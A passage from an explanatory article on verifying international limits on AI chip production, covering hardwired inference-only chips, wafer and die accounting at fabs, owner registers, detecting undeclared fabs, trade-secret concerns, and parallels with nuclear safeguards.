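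These chips are still unproven with large models. The HC1 uses 815 square millimetres of silicon for 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such dies, or about two full wafers, even if every die worked. TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, so a newer process would reduce this area. The chips would also need memory for users' conversations, which take up more space as they get longer.

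Chipmakers would not benefit equally. TSMC could sell wafers for inference-only chips instead of GPUs. But the HC1 uses neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could lose much of the market they are building new fabs to supply. Their losses would be smaller with programmable chips that accept only approved models, which might still use HBM. Nvidia would lose part of its advantage in connecting thousands of GPUs for training, though it also sells inference hardware.

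Switching products would also take time. Wei estimates that a customer's first product on an advanced process takes three to five years to reach high volume. A company could move faster by adapting an existing chip on a familiar process, and an older process would avoid the shortage of N3 wafers. But the chip might need new security features throughout its design to resist attempts to load an unapproved model.

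Governments would therefore have a difficult choice about when to stop GPU production. If they stopped it at the start of 2027 and replacements took two years, the world would have to manage with about 53 million H100-equivalents until the end of 2028. Chips that had been training models could run them instead, but a rapid rise in demand might still cause a shortage. If governments waited for the replacements, the stock of training-capable chips would grow to about 153 million H100-equivalents even if spending stayed flat, or 345 million if output kept growing at its recent rate. Governments would have to register and eventually retire them all, and owners would want compensation for chips that still worked.

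Smaller AI companies would struggle most. Before the paper appeared, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models had warned that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). He thought his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A hardwired pause could keep that gap in place for ten years, and the models chosen for the chips would determine which companies had anything to sell.

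Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them. Governments could regulate prices, require developers to license their models to several chipmakers, or let smaller companies catch up to the frontier before the pause applied to them. Catching up would require more training on GPUs, so this last option would delay the pause.

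## Checking what fabs produce

Governments would need to know what fabs were making to enforce a production cap or a switch to inference-only chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that even under a total ban on new AI chips, someone would have to check that the fabs had closed or were making only other products.

An inspector would have to establish three facts:

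- Declared fabs make only what they declare.
- The chips go to owners that the agreement allows.
- Nobody makes AI chips in quantity at an undeclared fab.

Each can fail while the others hold. For example, TSMC made about two million dies for Sophgo, and dies of that design turned up in Huawei's accelerators. TSMC may have counted every die correctly, and nobody needed a secret fab.

Researchers have paid less attention to fabs than to data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six include some way of tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

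### Following a wafer through a declared fab

A fab buys blank wafers and moves them from tool to tool in lots, commonly of 25. Its software logs each step. An inspector could compare these logs with deliveries of blank wafers and with the number of passes made by the EUV tools. At Patel's figure of 20 EUV passes for each N3 wafer, a fab that declares 10,000 wafers in a month should have made about 200,000 passes. If its tools made 220,000, it might have processed another 1,000 wafers. It might also have repeated some exposures after mistakes or printed test wafers, so the inspector would need those records too.

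The pattern for each layer comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* says a 5-nanometre chip needs about 81 masks and one fab runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year. Engineers try a mask on several EUV tools and may then use it only on the one that gives the best results, so the logs should show particular masks being used on particular machines.

A fab needs a secret set of masks to make a secret design. The inspector has to count wafers as well as check the masks, because the fab could use approved masks to make too many of an approved accelerator.

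Checking designs is harder, and a hardwired pause would depend on it, because a small change to an inference-only chip might let it train models. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys how someone could tamper with a chip between its design and its manufacture. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. For example, an inspector might examine the masks and take apart a few finished chips.

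When a wafer is complete, technicians test its dies electrically to see which work. Many manufacturers also burn a permanent identifier into each die at this stage. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that the standard identifier encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read the number years later through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. A forger could corrupt the number by blowing more of the fuses that store it, but would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with an ion beam to change it to a specific number.

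Cankaya infers from industry practice, not from any statement by TSMC, that the company records these numbers. It very likely does, since a foundry needs such records to trace its own manufacturing faults.

### A material balance

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, what the plant discards and what remains inside. For a fab whose stock of unfinished wafers stays constant, the balance for dies is simple:

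dies on the wafers = working dies + scrap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab processes 10,000 accelerator wafers a month, each with 60 dies. The fab declares a yield of 60%, but 70% of the dies work.

| Dies per month | True | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| On the wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Working | 420,000 | 360,000 |
| Scrap | 180,000 | 240,000 |

Both columns add up, so an inspector who has only the declared figures finds nothing wrong, even though 60,000 working dies disappear every month. That is enough for 360,000 accelerators a year at two dies each.

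The inspector can't dismiss a 60% yield as too low, because yields differ between products and change from month to month. Even if an expert could estimate the true yield to within two percentage points, the fab could still hide 12,000 dies a month, enough for 72,000 accelerators a year.

Counting the scrap exposes the fraud, because the fab has 60,000 fewer failed dies than it claims. If each die measures 800 square millimetres and is as thick as the wafer, the scrap weighs nearly 90 kilograms less than it should. The agreement would have to forbid the fab from crushing or selling failed dies before the count. The inspector could also pick 20 finished wafers at random and repeat the electrical test on independent equipment. That sample of 1,200 dies is enough to tell a yield of 70% from one of 60%, unless yield varies enormously between wafers.

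Memory provides a check from outside the foundry. At eight HBM stacks each, the hidden accelerators need 240,000 stacks a month, so hiding them would also require the memory makers to leave those stacks out of their accounts. This check wouldn't catch accelerators that use ordinary DRAM, as half of Huawei's do in 2026.

All these comparisons fail if someone can alter the records without being detected. Cankaya therefore wants TSMC to publish a hash of its chip list, which is a short code calculated from the whole list that changes if anyone alters a single entry. TSMC could publish a new hash for each batch while keeping the list secret. If inspectors later obtained the list, they could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to see whether the list had been changed.

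This would cost almost nothing, but it would only prove that nobody changed the list after publication. A fab could still leave chips off the list from the start. Cankaya finds that scenario contrived, since TSMC would have had to hide chips before anyone had much reason to. That is a good argument about chips made before an agreement, but it is weak for chips made under one, because a fab could then have a reason to hide them.

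### Registers of owners

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to verify compliance with limits on AI training. AI chips would occasionally save a trace of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Owners could evade inspection by hiding chips, so Shavit also proposes a directory of who owns each one.

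An international group of governments would monitor every advanced fab, for example with continuous video of the key machines. Each company that then handled the wafers, dies or finished chips would take responsibility for them, and if any went missing, the last recorded holder would be blamed. Final owners would have to report when they sold or scrapped a chip.

Inspectors could test the directory by sampling. If an owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has a 95% chance of choosing at least one that isn't there. The inspector would need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance of catching an owner who had moved only 100. Sampling can't reveal a chip that never entered the directory, so the directory's accuracy depends on the count at the fab.

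Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. They describe two methods. Governments with access to data centres could immediately send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Servers around the world could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. This relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Most of the techniques the paper reviews still need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace missing technology.

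Chips already sold are the largest gap. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges new production much easier to track than existing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could identify which company owned 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents). They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a central estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so some of the unaccounted-for chips are presumably there.

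Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is either. Epoch AI had identified the data centres of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller sites.

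Shavit expected old chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but how much less depends on how tightly an agreement limits output. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2029. If governments froze output at its 2026 level, those chips would still make up 13%. A stricter cap therefore makes it more dangerous to miss chips in the first inventory.

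*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts the share of chips that the two countries would track at 98.5%. By the earlier estimate, the untracked 1.5% would be more than enough to train another GPT-6 Astra.

### Undeclared fabs

A secret fab could be small by industry standards and still supply a large AI cluster. By the earlier estimate, SMIC needs about 3,400 wafers a month for all the Ascend 950s Huawei will make in 2026. Those chips have the computing power of roughly 600,000 H100s, so a hidden fab of that size could equip an Astra-sized cluster in about a year, given enough memory. With better technology, the fab could be even smaller. On Patel's assumptions, a single EUV tool can print about 29,500 N3 wafers a year, enough for half a gigawatt of Rubin systems if it prints nothing else.

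Such a fab would need many other tools and people who know how to use them. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists equipment, materials, design software, technical knowledge and skilled staff among the inputs chipmaking requires. Most of these inputs leave signs that outsiders might notice.

| Sign | Who might notice | How the owner might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV tools and their servicing | ASML | Use DUV tools, or Chinese EUV tools if they become available |
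| Other tools, parts, blank wafers and chemicals | Suppliers and customs officers | Buy them through a declared fab |
| A large, steady demand for electricity | Grid operators | Build a private power plant or choose an industrial area |
| Ultrapure water and liquid waste | Water companies and environmental officials | Share a site with a chemical plant |
| Hundreds of specialists | Former colleagues and recruiters | Borrow staff from declared fabs |
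| Construction of cleanrooms | Satellite analysts and builders | Pretend to build another kind of factory |

EUV tools are the best of these signs, because there are only a few hundred and ASML's engineers have to assemble each one at the fab. Governments could require ASML to report where every tool is and to stop servicing any that is moved without permission.

Shavit's plan assumes that countries can detect one another's new fabs, for example by watching the trade in lithography equipment. Watching ASML's sales is not enough if a country can do without its machines. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs foreign components. To detect new fabs, inspectors would have to watch Chinese toolmakers as closely as ASML.

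Electricity use is weaker evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten group fabs with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, which also draw a lot of power day and night, so a utility's records might show that a site was a factory without showing what it made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests electricity monitoring and satellite images for an easier task, checking that a known fab has shut down.

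Outside analysts have traced fabs in China, even though the country gives them little help. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a state-backed and rapidly expanding network of fabs around Huawei that gets around American export controls. Private researchers can therefore learn a good deal about such fabs, though this example doesn't show how many they have missed.

Published estimates of what a country could hide are vague. Koopmanschap and Barten think that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. They don't say how large a fab could be before someone found it, or how long finding it would take. Fithian is confident that nobody could easily build a secret supply chain, provided that American and Chinese intelligence agencies are determined to find it. The proposal summarised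 in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* assumes it will be about ten years before anyone can make computing power that others can't track. *The Closing Window* considers a manufacturing method that needs no giant fab, but calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term. These are all judgements by people who favour or study verification, and nobody has tested them by trying to hide a fab.

Inspectors have time to find a secret fab because fabs take years to build. TSMC needs at least three years to bring one to full output, and a less experienced builder working in secret would be unlikely to be faster. Intelligence agencies could miss the site for two years and still find it before it had made many chips.

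A government that wanted to make accelerators secretly would therefore probably do better to cheat inside a known fab. The 3,400 wafers a month in the example are only 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. The fab could declare them as phone processors or report them as scrap, and it would need no new building, tools or staff. Inspectors would have to visit every fab capable of making accelerators, including those that claimed to make none. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. The OECD's broader list has 48.

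### What TSMC would object to

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and they trust it with their plans. An inspector who examined masks could learn how Apple or AMD had designed a chip that wasn't yet on sale. Wafer counts would show how many chips each company expected to sell. Customers would learn from yield records how much TSMC earned from them, and Samsung and Intel would learn how far behind they were. Since inspectors would have to check phone and PC chips too, customers with no interest in AI would face the same risk.

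TSMC also has reason to fear that its own methods could be stolen. In August 2025, according to Cankaya, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on the company's screens. Inspections would let outsiders see some of the same information.

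Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguish data that a country might well share, such as overall traffic patterns, from data that nobody would share, such as state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A material balance requires both kinds. The total number of accelerator dies is fairly harmless to share, but the inspector can't confirm it without access to more sensitive figures.

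Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral organisations as verifiers and sharing data in ways that protect secrets. For example, a computer inside the fab could read the logs, identify customers only by code numbers, and report to the inspector whether the wafer and die counts balanced. The inspector would have to make sure the computer received genuine data. Cameras, scrap counts and repeated tests would help, and none requires the inspector to know the process recipe.

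Chipmakers also want some of this traceability. *Silicon Provenance*, from the industry's trade association, SEMI, recommends a continuous digital record from the raw wafer to the finished device, protected by codes against tampering and open to independent validation. The record is meant to catch counterfeits and sabotage, but an arms inspector could use it too. American export rules already rely on packaging companies to check transistor counts. Unlike those companies, which are commercial partners, a treaty inspector might work for a rival government.

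Chinese inspectors in TSMC's fabs would alarm Taiwan, and American inspectors in SMIC's fabs would alarm China. An American inspector who saw which tools SMIC could not replace would know what to put under export controls next. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle questions such as who inspects sites linked to the military. This objection applies directly to advanced fabs because they also make chips for weapons.

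*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes the more hopeful point that governments may accept more intrusive inspections if they become more worried about AI. However, TSMC's secrets would still be just as valuable to the inspectors.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The proposals borrow heavily from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the agency's system, in which countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where. Inspectors then check these declarations with measurements and surveillance at the declared sites. Some agreements also give them access to certain nearby buildings that contain no nuclear material.

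Shavit sees a close parallel with nuclear controls, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, much as the same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model. Shavit credits the nuclear system with helping to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons to nine, while 33 benefit from nuclear power.

In some ways, fabs should be easier to inspect than plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid. There are few fabs, and the most advanced depend on a machine from one supplier. Each die can also carry its own number, so an inspector who finds a chip in the wrong place can trace it to a particular wafer. At a nuclear processing plant, a few missing grams may be due to measurement error alone or to material stuck in a pipe.

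Nuclear inspectors have other advantages. Uranium gives off radiation, and a sample shows how enriched it is, whereas a chip that has left the fab gives off no such signal, and thousands fit in a lorry. Nuclear plants also have far fewer products and customers than a foundry, so inspectors can watch them closely without learning the plans of many electronics companies. Chip inspectors would also have to start with millions of unregistered chips already in private hands, a problem the IAEA doesn't have.

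Nuclear inspections also show the danger of concentrating on declared sites. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. Governments widened the inspectors' rights only after discovering the programme in 1991. Similarly, chip inspectors could count TSMC's output perfectly and still miss a fab in another country that was secretly making accelerators on wafers meant for phone chips.

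Nuclear inspectors have had decades to develop their methods, but nobody has yet run a trial inspection of this kind at an advanced fab, at least publicly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy changes now could make a later agreement cheaper and less threatening to each country's security. A trial could start without a treaty if, for example, TSMC let a neutral auditor account for one month's accelerator wafers, with the scrap kept for counting. The result would show how much error inspectors would have to tolerate and how much they would need to see.
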